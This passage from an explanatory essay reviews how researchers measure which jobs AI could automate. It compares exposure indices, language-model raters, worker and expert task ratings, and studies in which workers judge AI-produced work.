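### Which technology counts?

Epoch AI compared several older and newer measures and found "remarkably little agreement" between their predictions. The more recent *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a Gemini model to assess 18,797 O\*NET tasks under the conditions of each of 124 countries. It counts a task as exposed if current technology, including robots and ordinary rule-based software as well as AI, could take over a meaningful share of it at a reasonable cost.

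These are the correlations between the Atlas and other measures:

| Measure | Compared on | Overall Atlas exposure | Closest part of the Atlas, US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings | 18,739 tasks | 0.54 | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human ratings | 98 tasks | 0.75 | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings (zeta) | 923 occupations | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Felten and co-authors (AIOE) | 665 occupations | 0.31 | 0.61 |
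| Frey and Osborne | 582 occupations | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Webb, AI patents | 762 occupations | 0.14 | – |
| Webb, robot patents | 762 occupations | – | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.41 is weak for two measures that are both meant to show which occupations are exposed. An occupation's percentile rank differs between the two measures by an average of 25 points, compared with about 33 if the rankings were unrelated.

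Much of this disagreement is about which technology counts. A warehouse job may score high in the Atlas because robots can move boxes, and near zero on a measure of what language models can do. When Garg and colleagues kept only tasks that technology could automate by producing or transforming information, or by predicting and scoring, the correlation with zeta was 0.78. For Webb's robot measure they used physical tasks. (Frey and Osborne's closest match is overall exposure itself, so the 0.45 differs from the 0.29 only because it uses American conditions.)

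The figures in the first two rows, 0.54 and 0.75, cover different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that people rate tasks better than GPT-4 does. The 98 tasks with human ratings may be easier to judge. A fair comparison would need ratings from both people and GPT-4 for those same 98 tasks.

How closely exposure measures agree depends heavily on which technology they cover. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of generative AI exposure for British jobs. Its rank correlation is 0.80 with AIOE and 0.76 with the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, but only 0.31 with Webb's measure based on AI patents. The correlation with Frey and Osborne's scores is −0.58, so jobs that looked safe from automation in 2013 are more likely to rank as exposed now. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that recent measures converge in ranking high-wage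 jobs as more exposed.

Measures with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80 can still rank similar jobs very differently, because separating office work from manual work is enough to produce a fairly high correlation. In the British index, manual occupations such as elementary construction work stay near the bottom whichever language model rates them, but media professionals range from 1st to 15th out of 78 occupations depending on the model.

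### Nine language models and one prompt

To build that index, Henseke and colleagues gave nine language models from three companies the same prompt. The models rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or persuading people, in each of 25 occupational groups. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their own jobs. Two people with the same job title can therefore get different scores, which can't happen with an index based only on O\*NET's task lists.

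The models ranked jobs by exposure in a similar order, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. Most jobs score within about 0.1 or 0.2 of the average, so a model that gives every job a slightly higher score can move a large part of the workforce above 0.5.

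Henseke and colleagues also changed one thing at a time to see how well a single rating reproduced the order:

| What changed | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random variation between runs of the same model | 0.96 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 0.89 (GPT-4o) |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |

Rerunning the same model is a poor test of an index because it gives nearly the same ranking each time. A new version from the same company can change the ranking as much as switching to another company's model.

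Averaging all nine models' ratings raises the reliability from 0.75 to 0.96 but can't remove a bias the models share. They learn from much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI threatens. In Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and two co-authors call the approach "circular" because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. Henseke and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, since their index correlates about equally with human ratings (0.76) and GPT-4's ratings (0.75) on the older rubric. But the human raters may have picked up the same ideas about AI.

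Noise in the ratings also limits how closely workers and an index can match. If the errors in two sets of ratings are independent, their correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose workers' judgements of what AI can do are as noisy as WORKBank's ratings of desire, where averages over eight people have a reliability of about 0.30. With a single language model as the other rater, the ceiling is:

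√(0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 0.47

Even if workers and the index agreed perfectly apart from noise, their correlation would be only about 0.47. Averaging nine models would raise this maximum to 0.54. Asking 76 workers about each task would give their averages a reliability of 0.80 and raise the maximum to 0.77, even with one model. Researchers who find a weak correlation should check how many workers were asked about each task before concluding that workers misjudge AI.

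### When the rater changes the conclusion

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the standard rubric with several leading models and found agreement between models as low as 57%. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists' exposure was 10% when scored with GPT-4, just over 50% with GPT-5 and 80% with Claude.

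These differences affect research on employment. In county-level data, Yin and colleagues found a significant negative relationship between exposure and employment using one model's scores, and an insignificant positive one using another's. After Henseke and colleagues accounted for remote work, seven of their nine models gave a significant positive relationship between exposure and new job adverts since 2022, and two gave a slightly negative one. But all nine showed that pay in more exposed occupations has fallen relative to other occupations since 2022, although that trend began before ChatGPT.

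Averaging several indices is one way to handle their disagreement. Steele and Cruz compared six published projections, found marked differences, and averaged five, including one of their own, to give career advice. Averaging should reduce the influence of any one method. But if the indices measure exposure to different technologies, the average doesn't clearly measure exposure to any one of them.

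### What moves the scores?

The amount of time AI must save on a task for it to count as exposed strongly affects totals but has little effect on rankings. When Henseke and colleagues raised this threshold from 25% to 50% for one model, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of activities changed little (rank correlation 0.90). The answer format affected rankings more. Asking the same model to pick one exposure category, as the 2023 rubric does, instead of giving a probability for each lowered the correlation to 0.57. Part of that drop comes from ties, because a single category allows only three possible scores.

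The tools that raters assume matter even more for totals. Mouchel and colleagues had seven openly available models rate O\*NET's tasks for an AI system of 2026. The 2023 ratings put 41% of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or image capabilities, while the new models put only 12–24% there. But six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than the 13.5% in the 2023 ratings. Whether the new index finds more exposure or less therefore depends on how much credit the added software gets. These are the US workers, in millions, in occupations scoring above 0.5:

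| Credit for exposure that needs added software | 2023 ratings | New index, models weighted equally | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The totals also depend on what the raters read. With equal weights and half credit, the new index would have counted 69.0 million workers if the models had seen only the task, the occupation and the rubric. The count fell to 39.0 million when the models also got news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to base the label on the part of the task that takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues added all three together, so the effect of each is unknown. The instruction could plausibly explain much of the fall, because a nurse's task with five minutes of notes and an hour of physical care would no longer count as exposed.

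Some occupations scored much lower in the version fitted to Claude use than in the 2023 ratings. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Even so, the two rankings of occupations had a correlation of 0.91 when tasks that needed added software got half credit, but only 0.54 when those tasks got none.

The weights given to tasks can affect exposure scores as much as the ratings do. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by time, the score for massage therapists fell from 44% to 16%. The British index has a different weighting problem, because its 44 activities account for only about a third of working hours and the calculation treats the rest as equally exposed.

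The date of an index is hard to interpret because newer models don't consistently give higher exposure scores, even though AI can do more. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29 over three generations of Google's models, while with OpenAI's it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. So the five-fold jump in economists' exposure between GPT-4 and GPT-5 doesn't mean that AI improved five-fold, and some of it may come from differences in how the two models rate exposure.

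Exposure also varies by country, according to the Atlas's language-model ratings. In low-income economies, 43% of the task ratings would change from unexposed to exposed under American conditions, compared with 7% in high-income economies. The ranking of occupations in a typical high-income country correlates at 0.95 with the American one. This gives some support for using an O\*NET-based ranking in a country like Poland, but much less for using it in a poor country.

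### How workers' reports turned 47% into 9%

Workers' reports of their own tasks have already changed one famous estimate. Frey and Osborne, who gave everyone in an occupation the same score, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018) repeats that figure.

David Autor and Michael Handel tested the assumption behind such scores in *Putting Tasks to the Test* (2013), using a survey that asked American workers about the abstract, routine and manual tasks in their own jobs. Tasks varied substantially within occupations as well as between them. The differences between people in the same occupation also helped predict their pay. Random mistakes in filling out the survey wouldn't predict pay, so the differences are unlikely to be only mistakes.

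Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016) brought this variation into the estimate of automation risk in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that occupations with a high-risk label often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate. Their method combined Frey and Osborne's scores with a survey of workers' tasks, in roughly these steps:

1. Give each worker in the survey the Frey and Osborne score for their occupation.
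2. Estimate how the scores vary with the tasks that workers report.
3. Use that relationship to predict a new score for each worker from their own answers.
4. Count the workers whose predicted score is above 70%.

Across 21 countries, the share of jobs at high risk of automation was 9%, with 6% in Korea and 12% in Austria. This method allows for differences between workers in the same occupation, so a payroll clerk who spends most of the time on the phone to site managers can get a lower score than one who only enters hours. The different countries don't explain the gap from the 47% estimate. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), by the same economists, covered only the United States, and the share fell from 38% to 9% when they allowed for these differences.

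This method is open to a serious objection, because it can lower the count even if nobody's job is safer than Frey and Osborne thought. In a hypothetical workforce of 100 people, 47 are in occupations that score 0.90 and 53 are in occupations that score 0.20. The survey asks only whether they work mostly alone or mostly with others. The predicted score for each answer is the average occupational score of everyone who gave it.

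| Workers | Number | Score by occupation | Score from reported tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring occupation, mostly alone | 25 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| High-scoring occupation, mostly with people | 22 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Low-scoring occupation, mostly alone | 12 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Low-scoring occupation, mostly with people | 41 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| **Average score** | **100** | **0.53** | **0.53** |
| **Workers above 0.70** | | **47** | **0** |

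The average risk is the same in both columns, but the high-risk share drops from 47% to zero. The new scores are better if working with people does protect a job, but the drop is an artefact of weak questions if the survey missed what makes the high-scoring occupations easy to automate. Errors in workers' answers would also pull the predictions closer together. Arntz and colleagues asked about far more than one task, so their result is much less extreme than this, but some of the fall from 38% to 9% probably has the same cause.

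The lower figure also depends on the higher one, because it uses Frey and Osborne's scores as its starting point. Any error the AI researchers made about the 70 occupations therefore affects both estimates. Frey and Osborne have also objected that the model used personal characteristics such as education, since a taxi driver with a doctorate is no harder to replace with a self-driving car than one without.

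Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini repeated the exercise across 32 countries for the OECD in 2018. They used finer occupational categories and survey questions closer to the abilities that Frey and Osborne had considered hard to automate. They put 14% of jobs at high risk. This is about one and a half times the earlier estimate of 9%, so the details of the model matter, but it is far below the estimate of 47%.

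Autor and Handel's finding that people with the same job title do different work is stronger than any of these percentages. A better way to test what it means for automation would be to give experts detailed descriptions of individual workers' jobs, without the job titles, and ask them to rate each one. The ratings could then vary within an occupation without a regression pulling them towards the middle.

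## Do workers and experts pick the same tasks?

Two large studies have collected task ratings from both workers and experts, but only one asked both groups about the same thing. Gmyrek and colleagues asked both to judge how far generative AI could automate a task, so if the groups disagree, at least one has probably misjudged the task or the technology, or misunderstood the question. For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues asked workers how much they wanted AI to do a task and AI experts whether it could, so both groups could be right even if their ratings differ.

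### What the Polish workers rated

The ILO and NASK, a state research institute in Warsaw, jointly conducted the Polish survey. Participants first read a short explanation of what generative AI can do, such as writing text, translating and producing images. Each of the 1,640 participants then rated 35 tasks on a slider from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). They could also answer "I don't know", and they said whether they did each task or a similar one in their current job.

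The researchers dropped 105 people who answered "don't know" to most tasks. The others gave 52,558 usable ratings of 2,861 tasks, or about 18 per task.

Participants rated tasks from their major ISCO group, not from their own occupation, and these groups are very broad. Accountants and actors are both "professionals", so an accountant could have had to rate "developing one's own artistic concept of a role". For 91.5% of the tasks, participants did not report doing anything similar. Half of the participants had also never used generative AI, and another 26% used it only a few times a year. The survey is therefore much weaker evidence of what people think about their own tasks than its size suggests.

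Participants who did a task themselves tended to give it a higher score, especially if they had more experience of generative AI. Frequent users and people who expected AI to have a large effect on their occupation also gave higher scores. Gmyrek and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and didn't use it to weight the answers. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that workers protect their own tasks by calling them hard to automate. Another possible explanation is that people who readily say yes to one question also choose higher scores on the slider.

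### What the experts changed

The experts came from the ILO and its partner organisations, NASK and Poland's labour ministry. The researchers chose them for their knowledge of labour markets and did not require expertise in building AI. The experts reviewed 608 of the tasks. For each task, they saw the workers' average score and either kept it or entered their own.

Showing the experts the workers' average score probably made the two groups look more alike than they are. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and accepting the workers' score also took less effort than replacing it. The comparison would have been better if the experts had rated the tasks before seeing the workers' scores.

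Even so, the experts consistently gave lower scores than workers to tasks in craft, machine-operating and farming jobs. They lowered some scores for clerical and professional tasks and raised many others.

To settle the differences, the researchers gave both scores to two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5. They described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge, so that the models wouldn't automatically side with the experts. Each model proposed a score with a justification, and the researchers averaged the two. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.96, but this is limited evidence that they were accurate, because both models had been given the same two scores and could have made the same mistake.

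These are some of the largest corrections, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Workers | Experts | Final score | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weld with various methods and machines | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Generative AI can't do physical work |
| Run a card game, from checking the cards to paying out | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 | A person has to handle the cards and keep the dealing fair |
| Install and start up robots at new workstations | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 | AI can supply instructions, but the installation is hands-on |
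| Organise leisure activities for different age groups | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 | AI can suggest ideas, but a person has to respond to the group |
| Keep records of classes held with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 | AI can draft and summarise, but a person has to judge each child's progress |
| Make financial estimates for a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 | The calculations are structured and based on data |

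In all six cases the final score is closer to the experts' score, though only just for the class records.

Workers gave welding an average of 0.43, which may be reasonable if they were thinking of the robots that already weld in factories. The instruction was to rate how far "artificial intelligence" could automate each task, while the slider labels mentioned GenAI. The introduction explained the difference, but workers could easily have forgotten it by their thirtieth task.

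Some of the corrections may also remove noise. If these ratings were as noisy as WORKBank's ratings of desire, an average of 18 ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.49. The largest corrections would then include tasks whose averages were too high or too low by chance.

### From ratings to an index

The finished ILO–NASK index is several steps removed from what workers answered:

1. Workers rated 2,861 tasks.
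2. Experts reviewed 608 of these, and the two language models settled the final scores.
3. The same models adjusted the other 2,253 scores, using similar tasks from the reviewed set as a guide.
4. A language model used the adjusted scores as examples to predict scores for the 3,265 tasks in ISCO.
5. The researchers reviewed 364 tasks whose scores had changed by more than 25% since the ILO's 2023 index. They still disagreed about 64 of them, which they discussed as a group until they reached a consensus.
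6. With these decisions added to its examples, the model scored all 29,753 tasks on the Polish list.

NASK's *How will generative AI affect the labour market?* describes the expert stage as several rounds of "Delphi-style" discussion. In a Delphi exercise, experts compare their judgements and then revise them.

The index averages the task scores in each occupation with equal weights, because neither task list includes the frequency or importance of each task. An occupation belongs to the most exposed of four levels if its average is at least 0.6 and its average minus one standard deviation is at least 0.5. The second condition excludes occupations where a few very exposed tasks pull up the average. Thirteen occupations, most of them clerical, meet both conditions and make up 3.3% of employment worldwide. About a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation at one of the four levels.

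Polish workers' general expectations follow the index, but only loosely. Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed a separate sample of 2,168 working people for *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, a report from the same project. In occupations that the index classifies as unexposed, 17.1% expected major change or a complete transformation of their occupation within five years, compared with 29.8% in the most exposed occupations. The share who expected generative AI to harm their own position at work was 14% in the unexposed occupations and 29% in the most exposed.

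People in exposed jobs are more likely to expect change, but about 70% of them didn't predict major change. They may judge the technology correctly but doubt that their employers will adopt it within five years.

### German workers score below the experts

In Germany, by contrast, workers on average rated their occupations as less automatable than experts did. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports a survey of 3,012 employed people in mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It compares their beliefs about their own occupation with the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The tool shows the percentage of an occupation's core tasks that experts judge a computer or computer-controlled machine could fully perform. The gap between workers'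 estimates and these percentages was largest in highly automatable occupations.

Uncertainty alone would produce part of that pattern. Wrong answers can only be too low when the experts' figure for an occupation is 100%, and only too high when it is zero. People who were guessing would therefore seem to underestimate automation most in the most automatable jobs.

A later survey has the same problem for only one of the four occupations it covers. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked 1,736 German tax advisers, most of them self-employed, what share of the core tasks in these occupations could be automated, surveying them between November 2024 and April 2025.

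| Occupation | Job-Futuromat score | Respondents who gave a lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% |

The experts' figure for tax clerks was 100%, so any other answer counted as too low. Their figure for tax advisers was 62%, so respondents could have answered higher, but almost all answered lower. Respondents and experts ranked the occupations in much the same order, so they disagreed mainly about how high the percentages should be.

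Fear of losing one's job can't easily explain the low estimates for clerks and assistants, because many respondents were their employers. When Brüll and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents the experts' figures for all four occupations, those respondents raised their own estimates by an average of 9 to 13 percentage points. They may have learned from the figures or deferred to an official source.

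Both German papers call the lower figures underestimates, which assumes that the experts are right. But the Job-Futuromat classifies each core task as automatable or not and counts each one equally, however much time it takes. An employer whose clerks spend half the week chasing clients for missing receipts has good reason to give a figure below 100%.

The different benchmarks probably explain much of the contrast between the two countries. The Polish experts considered only generative AI, which can't weld, while the German score includes any computer-controlled machine. Workers may also give less extreme answers than experts. In the table of Polish corrections, the workers' averages range from 0.16 to 0.55 and the experts' from 0.05 to 0.64. Averaging the guesses of people who are unsure would produce that narrower range.

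### WORKBank's four zones

WORKBank's 52 experts knew much more about AI than the Polish panel was required to. They were 25 PhD students, six postdoctoral researchers, six professors and 15 people from industry, all with experience of AI agents or language models. At least two experts rated each task for how well current AI could do it, using the same five-point scale on which workers rated how much they wanted the task automated. When two experts' ratings were far apart, Shao and colleagues added more reviews.

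Combining the workers' desire with the experts' view of capability gives four zones:

| Zone | Workers' desire | Capability according to experts | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "green light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "red light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The zones make intuitive sense, since developers can start with the green-light tasks, should be careful with the red-light ones, and can do research on the R&D ones. But how tasks are sorted depends a lot on where the boundaries are drawn. The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, whereas only 46.1% of tasks have an average desire above 3. The difference is presumably tasks with an average of exactly 3, which can't be very different from those just below.

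Workers' wishes also depend very little on whether experts think AI can do a task well. In the table, desire is high for 58% of the tasks that experts think AI can do well and for 50% of those they think it can't. If the two ratings were unrelated, 41.7% of tasks would fall in the green-light zone, close to the actual 43.1%.

Shao and colleagues use the zones to argue that investment is going to the wrong tasks. They had a language model match companies funded by Y Combinator, a US start-up investor, to the tasks their products serve, and report that 41.0% of the matches were in the red-light and low-priority zones. But those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so they got slightly less than a proportional share of the matches. The start-ups seem to pay little attention to what workers want, but they aren't seeking out unwanted tasks either.

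### A correlation of 0.17

Across all 844 tasks, the rank correlation between workers' desire for automation and experts' capability ratings is 0.17. Workers gave their ratings supposing that AI could do the task completely, so the low correlation isn't evidence that they misunderstand what AI can do. It could still be close to zero if every worker in WORKBank were an expert on AI.

Noise in both sets of ratings also lowers the figure. Differences between tasks account for only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire, so an average of eight workers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.30.

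The experts agreed with each other much better. Their agreement on capability was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If that is the reliability of one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of two a reliability of:

(2 × 0.54) / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 0.70

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of what it would be without noise:

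0.17 / √(0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 0.37

Noise therefore seems to roughly halve the measured correlation. Even the corrected correlation of 0.37 is modest, since it means the two rankings share only about 14% of their variation.

This is an approximation, and several of its assumptions are doubtful:

- The formula is meant for ordinary correlations, while 0.17 is a rank correlation.
- It assumes that every task has the same number of ratings. In fact some tasks have fewer than eight workers' ratings, and some have more than two experts' ratings.
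- It assumes that the raters' errors are independent, but the extra reviews may have made the experts' ratings more alike.
- The 5% comes from a model that adjusts for workers' characteristics, while the correlation uses plain averages.

The 5% figure affects the corrected correlation most. The correlation would be 0.46 if the true share were 3%, and 0.30 if it were 10%. The observed correlation of 0.17 also has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which on its own gives a corrected range of roughly 0.23 to 0.52.

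A positive correlation isn't surprising. Record-keeping tends to be both tedious for people and easy for software.

### How much human involvement?

The Human Agency Scale allows a closer comparison because, on a literal reading, both groups were estimating how much human involvement a task needs. Shao and colleagues used majority votes to give each task one level from the workers and one from the experts. The levels matched for 26.9% of tasks. The workers' level was higher for 47.5%, and the experts' level was higher for the remaining 25.6% or so. According to the project's website, the workers' level was two steps higher for 16.4% of tasks.

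A match rate of 26.9% is low, since two groups choosing among five levels at random would match on 20% of tasks, and on more if both favoured the middle of the scale. But a majority vote is a crude way to summarise so few ratings. If two experts choose neighbouring levels, there is no majority, and with eight workers spread over five levels, one person can change the result.

Noise is a weaker explanation for why workers so often chose a higher level than experts, since random errors should lower about as many ratings as they raise. The exception is when experts choose H1, the bottom of the scale, where AI does the task alone, because workers can then only match them or go higher. Experts rated most tasks H1 in 16 of the 104 occupations, and these 16 include five of the ten occupations with the largest gaps between workers and experts.

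In four of those five occupations, the most common level among workers was H2, only one step up. These were medical transcriptionists, travel agents, bookkeeping clerks, and sales agents for securities and financial services. The fifth group, financial examiners, check whether financial institutions follow the law, and they mostly chose H4. An AI expert may be thinking of the documents to analyse and an examiner of who has to defend the findings, so both could be right about different parts of the job.

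For three of the ten occupations, the experts saw more need for people than the workers did. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3, an equal partnership, while experts mostly chose H5 for the engineers' tasks. Public relations specialists and transportation planners also chose H3, one level below the experts' choice. So even workers in skilled jobs don't always insist on a larger role than experts would give them.

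### Who is better placed to judge?

Workers usually know more about their tasks than AI experts do, but less about what AI can do. An expert who has only O\*NET's one-line task statement can't know that the payroll clerk doing the task spends most of the time on the phone. The clerk may not know that current AI can read a photograph of a handwritten time sheet.

The Polish interviews suggest that workers' experience with generative AI affects how they describe it. Troszyński and colleagues held 48 individual and eight group interviews, and compared people who used generative AI at least a few times a month with those who rarely or never did. Regular users talked about choosing the right tool for a task and checking its output. The others tended to describe it as a "digital helper" for simple tasks, and were more worried that it would replace people or stop them thinking for themselves.

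Gmyrek and colleagues preferred labour-market specialists because, they argue, technology experts tend to overstate what technology can do at work. For example, earlier studies gave clothing manufacture a high risk of automation, but machines struggled to stitch soft fabric. This warning is fair for physical work, but it is less clear that it applies to text and data. Between 2023 and 2025, the ILO researchers lowered many of their own scores for clerical work because tasks such as taking meeting notes still needed more human effort than they had expected. They also raised the scores of web developers and database specialists as AI improved. WORKBank's expert ratings date from early 2025 and are probably now too low for many tasks.

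People who both do a task and use AI often should be the best judges of whether AI could automate it. In the Polish survey, these people tended to give higher scores than everyone else, so the overall averages may be too low for some tasks. But there were few of them, and frequent users may be enthusiasts who overlook AI's mistakes.

Asking for a reason with each rating would help researchers decide whom to believe. Suppose an expert says AI could do all of the payroll clerk's task and the clerk says only part. If the clerk's reason is that site managers forget to send in their hours, the expert should probably lower the rating, because that is a fact about the job. If the reason is that AI can't read the time sheets, researchers can test this by giving it 50 time sheets and counting the errors.

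*JobBench* (2026) takes this second approach on a larger scale. It tests AI agents on 130 tasks in 35 occupations, based on the kinds of work that people in WORKBank most wanted to hand over. In one task, the agent must check several reference documents for the relevant facts. Tests like this are a much better guide to capability than the opinions of two experts, although WORKBank's noisy ratings of what people want to hand over still influence which tasks are tested.

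## What do workers say after seeing AI do the task?

The Polish workers and WORKBank's experts rated tasks without seeing AI attempt them. They had to imagine what it would produce, and people with different experience of AI imagine different things. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by showing workers what AI produced for a concrete example and asking whether it is good enough to use. The answer is still an opinion, but it is about a finished piece of work, which experienced workers often have to judge anyway.

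### Sixty thousand ratings

The largest study of this kind comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected 60,845 ratings of AI responses, covering 6,648 O\*NET tasks:

1. **Screening.** GPT-4 picked out the tasks where a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks, from which the study has covered 6,648 so far.
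2. **Examples.** GPT-5 turned each task into short scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information.
3. **Responses.** The researchers had 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, respond in no more than 700 words.
4. **Check by a worker.** Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, or got a different one.
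5. **Rating.** The same worker scored responses from five models from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would view them.

Nobody told the workers that AI had written the responses. That should limit the influence of fear or enthusiasm, although some workers probably guessed.

| Score | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful | At most 10% |
| 4–6 | Useful after editing | At least 30% |
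| 7 | Usable unedited, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable unedited, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable unedited, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

So 60% of responses were at least minimally sufficient, and 49.7% were at least of average quality. (The first two rows are bounds because the paper gives only the tenth percentile of the scores, which is 4.)

Workers gave the top score more often than a 7 or an 8. This may be because AI often outdoes the average worker, or because people on a paid panel are generous. The data can't separate these explanations because workers saw no responses written by people. That comparison matters because 60% would be an impressive figure for AI if managers would accept only 70% of human drafts unedited. Each example also had only about one rater, so the data don't show how often two workers would agree about the same response.

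Workers could catch specific errors. In one example, a waiter has to split a bill by hand after the till breaks down. One AI response charged two groups \$6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost \$6 during happy hour. A worker who only imagined what AI can do could easily miss an error like this, which is fairly easy to see on the bill.

### A plan for the task or the task itself?

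Some of the examples test much less than the O\*NET task they represent. For "Train people in computer system use," the task in the scenario is to design a 60–90 minute training session. The response the paper presents as good gives a sensible timetable, but someone still has to teach the session. It also includes a step for sending out a quiz link but contains no quiz questions. For helping students outside class, the tutor in the scenario has to outline a video call, not hold one.

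Workers confirmed that these examples were representative, but a plan can be representative of the written part of a job without covering the rest. The 60% is therefore a success rate for written work connected to a task, and it excludes tasks that failed the screening. Even if every example captured the whole task, the rate across all O\*NET tasks would be about 38% (0.626 × 0.60), assuming that AI could do none of the excluded tasks and that the tasks covered so far are typical of those that passed.

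The same problem affects the study's main finding, that success declines only slowly as tasks get longer. The fitted relationship is:

log-odds of acceptance = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

The fitted line gives an acceptance rate of about 68% for tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 62% for 100 minutes and 55% for 1,000 minutes. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, with a coefficient of −1.08 compared with −0.27 here. Errors in workers' time estimates could flatten the line, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the difference in the kinds of task matters more.

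Another possible reason is that the survey turned long tasks into short ones. In one example, reported to take a week, the task was to design a nine-month leadership programme. A specialist might need a week to consult managers and work out a budget, while the AI had to produce only a few hundred plausible words. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt AI on longer tasks. That would be true if workers compared the response with a week's work, but they may have compared it with what fits on two pages.

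The study is also out of date, because its newest model is from August 2025 and the 60% includes much older and smaller models. On tasks of about 90 minutes, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Extending the fitted trend to December 2026 gives about 81%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 for most of the tasks they studied, which they treat as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

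### When professionals compare AI's work with a colleague's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test developed by OpenAI, includes a human baseline, which the MIT study lacks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, and also produced the finished work. The tasks came with the spreadsheets, drawings or other files needed. For 220 of the tasks, other people in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI versions.

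In GDPval's first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so many comparisons were close or depended on taste. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The full instructions state what a manager wants, which a worker might instead know from last year's files.

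Models have since improved a lot. *LLM Benchmark Watch* lists a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. Since then, published results have tended to rank models against each other instead of against professionals. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs an adapted version scored with Elo ratings, as in chess. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives the July ratings as 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,760 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.6 Sol would beat GPT-5.5 in about 81% of comparisons. In September, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may simply have done less work on each one.

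A high score on GDPval doesn't mean AI can do every professional task. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best scored only 12%. They chose areas where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and they consider it a mistake to build such a test around O\*NET's occupations. That is reasonable for tracking the most advanced models, but a test of ordinary tasks is more useful for finding out what AI could take over from a payroll clerk.

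### One researcher's own job

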